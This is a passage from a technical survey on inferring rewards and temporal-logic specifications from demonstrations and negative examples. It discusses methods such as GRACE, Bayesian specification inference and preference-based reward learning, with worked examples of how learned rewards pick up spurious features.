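Here r(*s*) is the reward that the program gives to state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* there. D is close to 1 when the reward is high and close to 0 when it is very negative. If π(*a*|*s*) is 0.25 throughout, a program that gives 2 to every expert state and −4 to every negative state has a fitness of about −0.10. A program that gives 0 to every state has a fitness of about −1.83, so the comparison with negatives rules out the all-zero reward.

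The formula doesn't refer to the task, so a program gets a high fitness by scoring expert states above whatever negatives the researcher supplied. Fitness is a sum of logarithms of numbers below 1, so it can't exceed zero. The 1.0 that Sapora and colleagues report is an accuracy, meaning that every expert state scored higher than the negative states.

### An untrained agent in the maze

In BabyAI, the set of simulated maze tasks, the negative trajectories came from an untrained neural network with random initial weights. Sapora and colleagues collected about 500 expert and 500 negative trajectories for each of 20 levels, fitted the rewards on at most 16 levels and tested on the rest. A BabyAI run ends when the agent succeeds, so they counted only the last state of each expert run as a positive example.

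With eight expert trajectories per level, accuracy on the test trajectories reached 1.0. With enough demonstrations, a single negative trajectory was sufficient for 0.95. This efficiency probably comes more from the language model than from the negatives. Sapora and colleagues credit the model's prior knowledge, and in the version that covers many levels, the reward program also receives the goal in words, such as "the red ball". The test negatives came from the same kind of untrained agent as the training negatives, so the accuracy shows that the programs can recognise more aimless wandering, but not how they would score a competent agent doing the wrong thing.

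Some programs did have that weakness. On a level where the agent has to open two doors in a given order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. On a level where it has to carry two balls to different rooms, some rewards checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both. An untrained agent presumably almost never opens both doors or moves both balls, so its recordings contain hardly any examples of opening the doors in the wrong order or leaving the balls in the wrong rooms. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors, but they added none of the learner's runs in BabyAI because, they say, recovering the best reward did not require them.

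The result on a new level, OpenMatchingDoor, is harder to interpret. The room contains one key and several doors, and the agent has to open the door that matches the key's colour. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for agents trained on GRACE's reward. A wrong goal, such as "open a door", would explain the gap, since an agent that opened any door would sometimes choose the right one.

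Poor shaping could explain it equally well. A well-shaped reward rises as the agent makes progress, which guides training before the first success. A correct reward can be poorly shaped, and on the two-door level Sapora and colleagues saw agents get stuck until the language model reshaped the reward. Good shaping can also make a learned reward more effective for training than the true one. On a level called OpenDoorLoc, agents succeeded every time with GRACE's reward and only 39 per cent of the time with the true reward, which is zero until the task is complete. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether a learned reward has the wrong goal. Scoring the failed runs with the learned reward would be more informative, because a full score for opening the wrong door would show that the goal is wrong.

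### Recordings from other apps

AndroidControl is a collection of recordings of people using phone apps. Sapora and colleagues took 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch, all in the Clock app. The roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as Calculator, Calendar and Settings, and accuracy again reached 1.0.

A much simpler program could have separated much of this data by checking whether the screen belongs to the Clock app and ignoring the timer. The test negatives also came from other apps, so testing would not have exposed this shortcut. This is an inference from how the data were chosen, and there is no sign that GRACE took the shortcut.

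The published timer program is far more precise than the negatives required. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the right digits in order, and 100 for the exact time. That precision presumably comes from the written instruction and from what the language model had already learned about timers. The program gives the full 100 whether or not the timer is running. The user may have wanted that, but no recording of a calculator could show whether they did.

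Harder negatives could have ruled out the Clock-app shortcut. A stopwatch recording paired with the instruction to set a timer would have done so. So would the screens from the demonstrations where the task was still unfinished, which are near misses that require no new data. GRACE has an optional step that uses such screens. The language model identifies the expert states that complete the task and moves the others to the negatives. For AndroidControl, the model could remove screens it judged unnecessary, but this blocks the shortcut only if those screens are added to the negatives.

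### The learner's own runs

In MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the learner controls a jointed body such as a one-legged hopper, Sapora and colleagues added trajectories from the learner ten times. They revised the reward only when it performed badly on the new trajectories. Unlike recordings made in advance, these negative examples change as the learner does, but each batch requires more training.

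For one published hopper reward, the language model could write code to compare the average and spread of each measurement between expert and negative states. The resulting program gives bonuses and penalties for numbered measurements, with comments such as "expert states are typically negative", but contains no explicit statement of what the hopper should do. It does reward positive values of measurement 5, which is forward speed in the usual layout of this task, so that part is close to the real aim. Hoppers trained with GRACE scored 2,143 or 2,106 on the true reward, depending on the language model, while hoppers trained on the true reward itself scored 2,212.

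However, the comments don't always match what the program does. One comment describes a bonus for negative values of measurement 0, but the code adds twice the negative value, which lowers the score. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the score by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, the reverse of what the comments describe. A reader who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward, even though the code is open to inspection.

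### The tightest formula of limited size

Recordings of failure can be impossible to collect, since nobody wants self-driving cars to hit pedestrians just to provide negative examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) therefore work from demonstrations alone in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. Choosing the formula that accepts as few trajectories as possible would exclude the formula "true", which accepts every trajectory, but the chosen formula would accept only the demonstrations themselves.

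Their solution is to limit the size of the formula and look for the tightest one within the limit. One formula is tighter than another if it accepts only some of the trajectories that the other accepts and no others. The size limit is meant to stop a formula from simply listing the demonstrations. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random behaviour, this approach needs no model of the environment.

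One of their algorithms manufactures negative examples as it goes. It keeps the best formula so far and compares each new candidate with it:

- If the candidate is tighter, the algorithm finds a trajectory that only the old formula accepts. It adds this trajectory to the negatives, which eliminates the old formula.
- If the candidate accepts a trajectory that the best formula rejects, that trajectory joins the negatives and eliminates the candidate.
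- If the two formulas accept the same trajectories, the algorithm discards the candidate.

Nobody has judged any of these trajectories to be bad. Each is negative only because a formula can fit the demonstrations without accepting it.

Roy and colleagues tested two algorithms on 12 common formulas, with 10,000 accepted trajectories for each. The faster one returned a formula at least as specific as the true one in five cases, and the other did so in three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula accepted something that the true one rejects. Time limits and a shortcut in the faster algorithm may be partly responsible. But the computer scientist E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, even in principle, positive examples alone are not enough to identify formulas of this kind exactly, because every further demonstration will agree with a formula that is too broad.

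Searching for the tightest formula can also lead to the opposite error. The method learned from simulated flights that a drone "always glides, or it never glides". That rule rejects a flight that begins under power and ends in a glide. It may describe a real constraint, or only the flights in the sample, which the team had already sorted into groups of similar flights. In the storeroom, the same search would favour a formula that requires staying near the left-hand wall and never reversing, as far as the size limit allowed.

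In the five-step corridor, a search for the formula that accepts the fewest of the possible runs would always select "never move left" over "reach cell 4", because "never move left" accepts only one of the three runs that reach the cell.

### Using the demonstrator's effort

The effort that a demonstrator puts in gives a reason to treat some habits as requirements and others as accidents. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator satisfies an unknown formula while keeping some cost low, such as the length of the path. The demonstration may cost at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest trajectory that satisfies the formula, where δ is a known allowance for imperfection. It follows that any possible trajectory with

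cost < cost of the demonstration / (1 + δ)

must violate the formula. If it satisfied the formula, the demonstration would be more wasteful than the assumption permits.

A computer can therefore generate negative examples without anyone performing them. It proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then plans a low-cost trajectory that satisfies the formula. If the trajectory's cost is below the threshold, the computer adds it to the negative examples and proposes another formula.

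The result depends heavily on δ. Suppose the straight line across the wet floor is 10 metres long, the shortest dry route is 12 metres, and the worker drives 14 metres because they habitually stay near the left-hand wall.

| δ | Threshold | Routes treated as violations | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.7 m | Straight line and shortest dry route | Too narrow: the wall looks compulsory |
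| 0.2 | 11.7 m | Straight line only | The wet floor explains the detour |
| 0.5 | 9.3 m | Neither | Too broad: nothing rules out the wet floor |

Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. That helps with occasional clumsiness, but a worker who always drives near the wall would repeat the same detour in every recording. The method also has to assume the right cost function. If the worker is minimising turns but the method assumes distance, it will infer false constraints to explain the extra metres.

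When the assumption of efficiency holds, it can keep harmless habits out of the learned specification. In one experiment, two human demonstrations in virtual reality taught a simulated robot arm to fill a cup, pick it up and deliver it. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant region, but the learned formula did not include it. Passing through the region did not make the demonstrations less efficient, so the assumption gave no reason to think it necessary. The limit on the formula's length also helped to exclude the region.

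The same reasoning can miss a real requirement. Chou and colleagues had a simulated robot visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, their method failed to learn that the coffee machine must come before the goal, because the most efficient route on that map already followed that order. On a second map, the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine first, and with both demonstrations the method recovered the full formula.

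They also compared their method with TeLEx, which looks for a tight fit to the demonstrations. The task was to identify the region that had drawn a demonstrator away from the straight path to the goal. TeLEx returned a different region on different attempts, each with a tight fit, while the cost-based method found the correct one. The comparison favours their method, since the demonstrator really was minimising path length and the method was given that information.

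### A random policy as a tie-breaker

Random behaviour can have a smaller role than supplying trajectories for a specification to reject. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, first use the demonstrations to find a whole set of rewards under which the expert is close to optimal. That set always includes the all-zero reward. To choose one member, they take the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of a policy that picks every action with equal probability:

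maximise Σ r(*s*, *a*) · [d_E(*s*, *a*) − d_U(*s*, *a*)] over the rewards in the set.

Here d_E and d_U measure how often the expert and the random policy take action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. A random run that happens to perform well has little effect, because it shifts an average only slightly. The chosen reward must also keep the expert close to optimal, whatever the random runs contain. In simulated problems with ten states and two actions, Kim and colleagues found that a few random trajectories were enough to avoid a useless reward.

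Choosing the reward with the widest gap is only a preference among rewards that fit the demonstrations. In the four-step corridor, without discounting, a reward of 1 for every move to the right gives the expert 4 points and the random robot 2 on average, a gap of 2. A reward of 1 for arriving in cell 4 gives the expert 1 point and the random robot 1/16 on average, a gap of about 0.94. The rule therefore ranks the reward for each move higher, even if the worker cared only about the arrival.

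The method also gives a reward of zero to any action the expert never took in a given state. In the storeroom, the worker never drove onto the wet floor and never visited one of the dry corners. Driving in either place would therefore score zero, however often it happened in the random runs.

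## Choosing the language and how strongly to prefer short formulas

Good negative examples help only if the language contains a formula that excludes them for the right reason. The search can combine only the predicates that the storeroom robot's engineers chose to log.

### Conditions the language cannot express

Suppose two corridors lead from the shelf to the desk, and a leaking roof has soaked the right-hand one. The robot has no floor sensor, and its log records only *parcel*, *desk* and *left*, which is true while the robot is in the left corridor. The worker makes ten deliveries through the left corridor, and the negative examples are ten deliveries through the right one. "Deliver through the left corridor" separates the two sets perfectly, and the language contains no formula about water that the learner could choose instead.

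| Where the water is | Route the worker wants | Effect of the learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Right corridor, as recorded | Left | None: the formula and the worker agree |
| Nowhere | Either | Rejects good deliveries through the right corridor |
| Left corridor | Right | Sends the robot through the water and rejects the dry route |

As long as the leak stays where it is, all further recordings would fit this stand-in. Recordings from other days could show that it is wrong. Suppose the water is on the right on eight days and on the left on two, with one good and one bad delivery each day. The stand-in then misclassifies two good deliveries and two bad ones, or 20 per cent of the recordings. No other formula in this language can do better, because a good delivery on one day and a bad one on another look identical in the log.

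In one set of tests, Fahim and colleagues allowed up to 25 per cent of recordings to be misclassified. A search with that setting would accept the left-corridor formula. Such tolerance is sensible when people mislabel recordings, but identical logs with opposite labels can also mean that a predicate is missing, especially if the contradictions all fall on certain days.

### What a length penalty removes

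Even if the log includes *wet*, a preference for short formulas can leave it out. Take a simple scoring rule for formulas that accept every demonstration:

score = share of negative examples rejected − λ × number of symbols.

The number λ is the penalty for each symbol in a formula. Suppose there are 200 negative examples: 190 random runs that never deliver anything, six earlier attempts by the robot that deliver across the wet floor, and four attempts that deliver by a dry route but reverse along the way. The worker doesn't mind reversing, so the last four are mislabeled successes.

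| Formula | Symbols | Negatives rejected | Score, λ = 0.002 | Score, λ = 0.006 | Score, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 4 | 190 | 0.942 | 0.926 | **0.910** |
| Deliver and stay off the wet floor (intended) | 8 | 196 | 0.964 | **0.932** | 0.900 |
| Deliver, stay off the wet floor and never reverse | 12 | 200 | **0.976** | 0.928 | 0.880 |

The learner selects the intended formula only if λ is between 0.005 and 0.0075, and nothing in the recordings indicates that range. The range also depends on the mix of negative examples. Adding 800 more random runs that deliver nothing lowers it to between 0.001 and 0.0015, so at λ = 0.006 the learner now selects "deliver" alone. The extra runs reduce the share of negative examples on which the wet-floor clause makes a difference, but they contain no evidence against the clause.

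If all the negative examples are random runs without a delivery, the three formulas fit the data equally well, and the learner selects the shortest at any positive λ. Safety conditions are especially likely to be lost this way, because random behaviour usually fails at the main task first. Preferring short formulas amounts to assuming that people want few things. This helps to exclude demonstrators' habits, but it also excludes precautions unless the data include a run that looks competent and breaks them.

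Fahim and colleagues' results contain clear examples of lost conditions. Their method tolerates wrong labels and also assumes that up to *k* entries in each recording may be wrong. With two predicates and *k* = 1, a two-step recording has five possible versions, and the formula has to fit only one of them. Allowing for these errors makes sense when sensors are faulty, but it also lets short formulas fit more easily.

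In one test, the intended rule for a heating and cooling system was G((*hot* ∧ *occupied*) → X *cooling*), which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four trials, the method learned G(*cooling* → *occupied*), which means that the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This formula omits temperature and reverses the implication. A system that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy it, even when the room was hot and occupied.

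The researchers required the formula to mention *cooling* and *occupied*, and it contained only those two predicates. They consider it closer to the intended behaviour than the results of an older method without that requirement. Those results included "hot at the next step". In a separate test, the intended formula was G ¬*x* ("never *x*"), but the learned formula was ¬*x*, which applies only to the first step.

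### Thresholds copied from the recordings

If there is no penalty for length, the search can add a clause for every regularity in the demonstrations. Suppose the worker's ten deliveries ranged from 31 to 39 seconds. A formula that requires a time in that interval has about an 18 per cent chance of rejecting an eleventh delivery made in the same way. This is because the new time is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, and it falls outside the interval if it is the shortest or the longest. With intervals for five unrelated measurements, the formula would reject about 63 per cent of good deliveries.

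A penalty on symbols is only a partial remedy because it usually doesn't count the digits of a threshold, so "within 39.2 seconds" receives the same penalty as "within a minute".

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) search for formulas without a fixed template and fit the thresholds as they go. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, assumes that the task reward is known and looks for the constraint the demonstrator obeyed while pursuing it. A genetic search proposes a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier policies often violate. The program then trains a new policy to maximize reward under that formula, and the search starts again.

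The length penalty in *ILCL* grows with (number of nodes − 2)², where the nodes are the operators and predicates. Going from four nodes to eight adds 32 units of penalty, and going from eight to twelve adds 64. If each requirement adds four nodes, the third therefore has to improve the fit twice as much as the second to offset its penalty, however important it is.

The learned thresholds were often close to the true ones. In one navigation task, the agent had to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned values were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Of the runs that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3 per cent broke the intended one.

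For a robot inserting a peg into a shallow hole, the intended formula required a tilt of more than 34.9 degrees at some point. The learned formula also required the tilt to be below 39.4 degrees at that point, an upper limit that probably reflects the range of the demonstrations. In this task, 11.2 per cent of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the intended one. The figure was 18.5 per cent in a task that required visiting red, green and blue regions in that order. A run that starts in a red region satisfies the learned formula for that task immediately, without visiting the other two.

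When Cho and colleagues trained policies for holes at new angles, 63.3 per cent of the runs broke the intended rule. The formula was only partly responsible, because their training method treats a constraint as a penalty that it can trade against reward. The comparison methods did worse, and all but one of their violation rates in new environments were above 85.9 per cent. A wrong assumption about the reward can also lead to false constraints, as a wrong cost function can in Chou and colleagues' method.

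### A prior that expects many conditions

Bayesian inference replaces the single number λ with two explicit assumptions. The *prior* is the probability of each formula before seeing the recordings, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the recordings if that formula is correct. Multiplying the two gives each formula a score for ranking. Two papers by Shah, Kamath and colleagues use this approach. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018) applied it to temporal logic, and *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023) added negative examples and further tests.

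Shah and colleagues' formulas join three kinds of clause with "and": conditions that must always hold, subtasks the demonstrator must complete, and orderings between subtasks. The prior includes each candidate condition and subtask with probability 0.8, so it favors long formulas. For the orderings, they compared priors based on one complete sequence, several separate sequences, and branching trees.

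The likelihood also favors longer formulas. A formula with *N* clauses has 2^*N* possible patterns of true and false clauses, which the method treats as equally likely. Each demonstration that satisfies an additional clause therefore doubles the likelihood of the formula with that clause relative to the formula without it. Ten such demonstrations multiply the relative likelihood by 2^10, or 1,024. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that assigns the same value to any satisfied formula, but it tended to select simple, uninformative ones.

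In simulations, an agent visited marked points while avoiding threats. When only some visits had a fixed order, the correct formula was among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations. Inference with the separate-sequences prior eventually recovered the exact formula when all visits had a fixed order, but inference with the tree prior had not done so after 30 demonstrations.

In a real table-setting task, six people gave 71 demonstrations. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place the required pieces, and put down the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl. With the separate-sequence prior, the correct formula ranked among the top five in every test. With the tree prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon, although four demonstrations broke that rule. Shah and colleagues say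 that such extra orderings over-constrain a task without causing incorrect behaviour. That is true if the robot can always follow them, but a robot that receives the spoon first would have to wait for a fork.

They report more than 90 per cent similarity between the learned and correct formulas, measured by the share of clauses in common. The correct formula for the table has 12 clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the orderings, including the implied one between the large plate and the bowl. A formula that omitted only the centrepiece would score 11/12, or about 92 per cent, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that the formula includes the one safety condition.

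The prior assumes that the person probably wants most of what is on the engineers' list. It also assumes the list is complete, since Shah and colleagues take all the predicates as given. The first assumption led to errors in simulated air-combat exercises. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, the learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75 per cent of its fighters. Neither is necessary, but both often happened when the objective was met.

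### Credit for doing better than chance

Treating every clause as a coin toss gives too much credit to conditions that hold anyway. "Never touch the ceiling" would gain the same factor of 1,024 from ten storeroom demonstrations, even for a robot that cannot leave the floor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead use the probability that random actions satisfy the formula. Let *p* be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, *q* the probability that random actions do, and *n* the number of demonstrations. If *p* is at least *q*, the formula's probability is proportional to

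exp(*n* · [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]),

and otherwise it is zero. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming nothing about the demonstrator beyond how often they satisfy the formula. When every demonstration satisfies the formula, the bracket is simply ln(1/*q*). The ceiling rule has *q* = 1 and earns nothing.

This likelihood can keep a safety clause that the earlier scoring rule would drop. Suppose one random run in 1,000 makes a delivery, and half of those deliveries cross the wet floor. "Deliver" scores ln 1,000, or 6.91, per demonstration, and "deliver and stay off the wet floor" scores ln 2,000, or 7.60. Over ten demonstrations, the difference makes the longer formula 1,024 times as probable. The share of random runs rejected differs by only 0.05 percentage points between the two formulas. However, the likelihood requires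 an accurate value of *q*. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues could calculate it exactly for a small grid, but estimating such rare events by sampling takes a great many runs.

A clause that describes only a habit can raise the credit too. If half of the random dry deliveries keep to the left-hand wall, adding a clause that requires this raises the credit per demonstration by ln 2, or 0.69, from 7.60 to 8.29. The likelihood has no length penalty, so among formulas that accept the same demonstrations, it is highest for the one that random behaviour satisfies least often. The tightest-formula methods favour much the same formulas. The list of candidates limits how restrictive the selected formula can be. In the grid experiment, the search started with the rules that the robot must recharge and avoid lava, and it considered 930 candidates for an additional rule. From five demonstrations, it selected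 the correct one, which requires a robot that has stepped in water to visit a drying tile before recharging.

Requiring *p* to be at least *q* assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the intended formula at least as often as random actions would. This is reasonable for a whole task but can fail for a safety clause on its own. A robot acting at random might never get far from its charger and so stay off the wet floor in 99 per cent of runs, while a worker who drives past the wet patch clips its edge once in ten deliveries. "Stay off the wet floor" then has a probability of zero. Combining it with "deliver" avoids the zero, but the combined formula scores 6.52 per demonstration, less than the 6.91 for "deliver" alone.

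### Weighing length against surprise

Detours can also serve as evidence, as they do in Chou and colleagues' cost-based method. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, look for the task that minimises

length of the task description + θ × surprise of the demonstrations.

Surprise is −ln of the probability that a fairly competent planner with that task would have produced the demonstrations. In the paper's example, an agent slips into water and goes out of its way to reach a drying tile. This is surprising if its only task is to recharge without touching lava, but much less surprising if it has to dry off first. The program finds a surprising choice like this, marks a more direct route as a failure, and searches for small state machines that fit the new labels. When given part of the task in advance, the program found a probable answer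 from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds.

Because surprise adds up over demonstrations, a fixed length penalty matters less as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose a planner that only has to deliver would take the storeroom's dry detour in 5 per cent of runs, and one that must also stay dry would take it in 90 per cent. The wet-floor clause then reduces surprise by ln 18, or about 2.9, for each demonstration that takes the detour. If the clause adds 12 units of length and θ is 1, at least five such demonstrations are needed to justify it.

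Now suppose a planner on the dry route would keep to the left-hand wall half the time anyway. Requiring it to always do so reduces surprise by at most 0.69 per demonstration, so 18 identical demonstrations are enough to add the habit to the specification. More recordings help only if the worker varies whatever doesn't matter to the task. The method assumes that detours have a reason within the task, so it also makes mistakes when the worker takes a detour out of routine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also point out that demonstrations can't teach a learner to avoid a hazard that is absent from the workspace, so that rule would have to come from prior knowledge.

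### Program sketches

An engineer who already knows part of the task can write that part down. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) starts from a *sketch*, a reward program with some numbers left blank, and uses demonstrations to fill in the blanks. The engineer can also state inequalities that the numbers should satisfy.

In one of their maze tasks, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The sketch has blanks for the rewards for these events, for closing the door and for dropping the key before using it. If the agent gained 2 points for picking up the key and lost 1 for dropping it, it could gain a point each time it did both, and would have no reason to go on to the door. An inequality prevents this by requiring the two rewards to add up to zero or less.

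One demonstration worked about as well as ten on two of three tasks, but on the third, performance fell sharply with fewer than six. Zhou and Li also filled the blanks with random numbers that satisfied the inequalities. In a large version of the key-and-door maze, agents trained with these numbers learned faster than agents that received a reward only at the goal. Much of the useful information therefore came from the engineer. In a harder maze with several rooms, the random numbers slowed training, and the values learned from demonstrations worked best.

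A sketch relies on its author to name every event that matters. If it has no line about the wet floor, the demonstrations cannot add one. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) suggests that such omissions are common. The researchers generated initial demonstrations of object placement from 12 conditions, then compared these conditions with the specifications participants wrote and the demonstrations they gave. Three of the conditions appeared in at least 80 per cent of the formal specifications, but each of the other nine appeared in 20 per cent or fewer. Participants' demonstrations reflected more of the conditions than either their formal specifications or their descriptions in ordinary language.

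The comparison makes demonstrations look somewhat better than they are, because people can satisfy a condition without caring about it. It is still a reason to treat a written specification as a minimum and let the search add to it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did this when they fixed the rules about recharging and lava and learned the rule about water.

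## Features that distinguish experts without being the goal

Adding a missing predicate lets the search express the intended formula, but also gives it more ways to describe the demonstrations. Some wrong descriptions recur across tasks because competent behaviour shares many features whatever its purpose. The table lists five kinds of spurious feature, with examples from the storeroom. The last column describes a policy trained only on that row's example.

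| Kind of feature | Why it separates | Example | What the trained policy would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | Random actions make a robot jerk, fall over and retrace its path | G *smooth*, where *smooth* means that the speed hardly changes between steps | Stay parked, since a motionless robot is perfectly smooth |
| Step on the way to the goal | Random behaviour rarely gets even that far | F *parcel* | Pick up the parcel and stop |
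| Quantity that tracks the goal only in the recorded region | Every demonstration approaches the desk from the same side | A reward for each metre travelled towards the front wall | Drive past the desk and press against the wall |
| Demonstrator's habit | The worker does it every time and a random robot seldom does | G *leftwall* | Stay by the wall or, if the formula also requires a delivery, deliver only by that route |
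| Trace of the recording | Expert runs end at the delivery and random runs continue to a time limit | "The run ends within 100 seconds" | Switch itself off |

Including a worker's habit in a specification makes it too strict, so a policy that satisfies the whole formula usually stays close to what the worker did. The other kinds of feature tend to make the specification too permissive, so training can produce a policy that behaves very differently from the demonstrations.

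### Competence and progress

Smooth, upright and direct movement scores highly when demonstrations are compared with random behaviour. In the four-step corridor, for example, the rules "never be in the same cell twice" and "reach cell 4" accept the same single run. In a longer corridor, a robot trained on the first rule would go straight past the goal.

Intermediate steps distinguish experts almost as well as the goal does. Many robotics researchers deliberately reward such steps as a form of shaping. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that these methods often assume that later moments in a successful demonstration are closer to the goal. For example, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million recordings. In an expert recording with *T* frames, they labeled frame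 *t* with progress *t*/*T*.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress if the demonstrator hesitates or makes a mistake. *UR-VC* (2026) points out that the time label keeps rising while a robot stalls or undoes its work. Labels for the same moment also differ between runs. If the worker picks up the parcel after 15 seconds, that moment gets a label of 0.48 in a 31-second run and 0.38 in a 39-second run. The paper proposes combining the labels of similar states from different runs. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that can also predict stable or falling progress, and Liang and colleagues add videos played partly backwards, with falling labels.

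A policy trained on a faulty progress reward can settle in a state that only looks nearly finished. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports such a case in a simulated task where a robot has to assemble a nut. A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, supplied the reward and often signalled success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

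### High accuracy and failed tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-measured early case of spurious features in learned rewards. It used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

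For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 324 trajectories with different amounts of noise. At each step, a random action replaced the expert's with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on the trajectory. They compared every trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They then trained a neural network to predict these preferences, using the formula

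P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total learned rewards of the two trajectories. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other trajectories, and finally trained policies on the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned score of the policy trained on the learned reward | Learned score of the policy trained on the true reward |
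|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns rule out failed training as the explanation. If reinforcement learning had failed to find good behaviour, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher under the learned reward too. Instead, the bad policies scored highest under the learned reward. On HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the largest data set gave the opposite result. Under the learned reward, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191, so the training was at fault there.

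In Feeding, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth in any direction. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to use the signed difference along one axis instead. In simplified form, let *d* be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres. The true reward contains −|*d*| and the learned one −*d*. These are equal when the spoon is at or in front of the mouth, but at 20 centimetres beyond it, the true value is −20 and the learned value is +20. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

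The arm in Reacher folded up and spun very fast. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the spinning arm moved far faster than any recorded arm, so even a small reward for speed added up. The network correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target, so the test pairs did not reveal the problem. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

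Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on Reacher. It didn't solve the problem in Feeding, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant and the network used it incorrectly. In Itch Scratching, adding an input for whether a scratch had occurred helped much more than extra data or a larger network. All the measurements needed to work this out were already available, so making a predicate explicit can matter even when the language could in principle express it.

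Missing information can also cause a learned reward to treat an intermediate step as the whole goal. In a further comparison on Feeding, a reward learned with all the relevant measurements led to 97 per cent success, so the signed-distance error is not inevitable in that task. When the reward was learned without measurements of the food, success fell to 4 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing measurements were needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

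Tien and colleagues tried two remedies that should keep a policy closer to the data. Penalising behaviour that differed from the recordings made the results worse, because the policy exploited errors in the penalty too. Over 50 rounds, they also added trajectories from the latest policy to the comparisons, but the learned reward still led to poor policies despite its low test error.

These experiments used preference labels rather than expert and random labels. Preference labels contain more information because they also rank the partly noisy runs against each other. If every expert run is better than every random one, any reward that ranks all the pairs correctly also separates the expert runs from the random ones. But a reward can separate those two groups and still rank other pairs incorrectly, so expert and random labels from the same trajectories leave at least as many wrong rewards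 possible. The accuracies and success rates don't apply to formula learning, but the mechanism does. A feature can match the goal throughout the training and test data, then stop matching it in situations the policy reaches through training. The 52,326 pairs come from only 324 trajectories, so the number of pairs doesn't show that the recordings covered the space well.

### Coincidences and habits

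Two properties of an object can coincide in the training data, and a learned reward may then follow the wrong one. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training comparisons for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. The learned reward ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed the same, but only 54 per cent when the larger cube was blue. When the network received camera images instead of measurements, the same colour change reduced accuracy from 83 to 17 per cent, which means the reward mostly favoured the wrong cube. The size of the effect varied by task. For pushing a cube, accuracy with measurements stayed at 99 per cent.

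More varied data helped somewhat. Training a single model on four tasks, two with large red cubes and two with large blue ones, raised accuracy on picking with images and swapped colours to 53 per cent. Hwang and colleagues then attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method splits the learned reward into a part aligned with the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference, which raised accuracy to 96 per cent. In a two-task version with measurements, accuracy was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. The reasons came from a program that knew the correct answer, so these figures probably overstate what real people's explanations would achieve.

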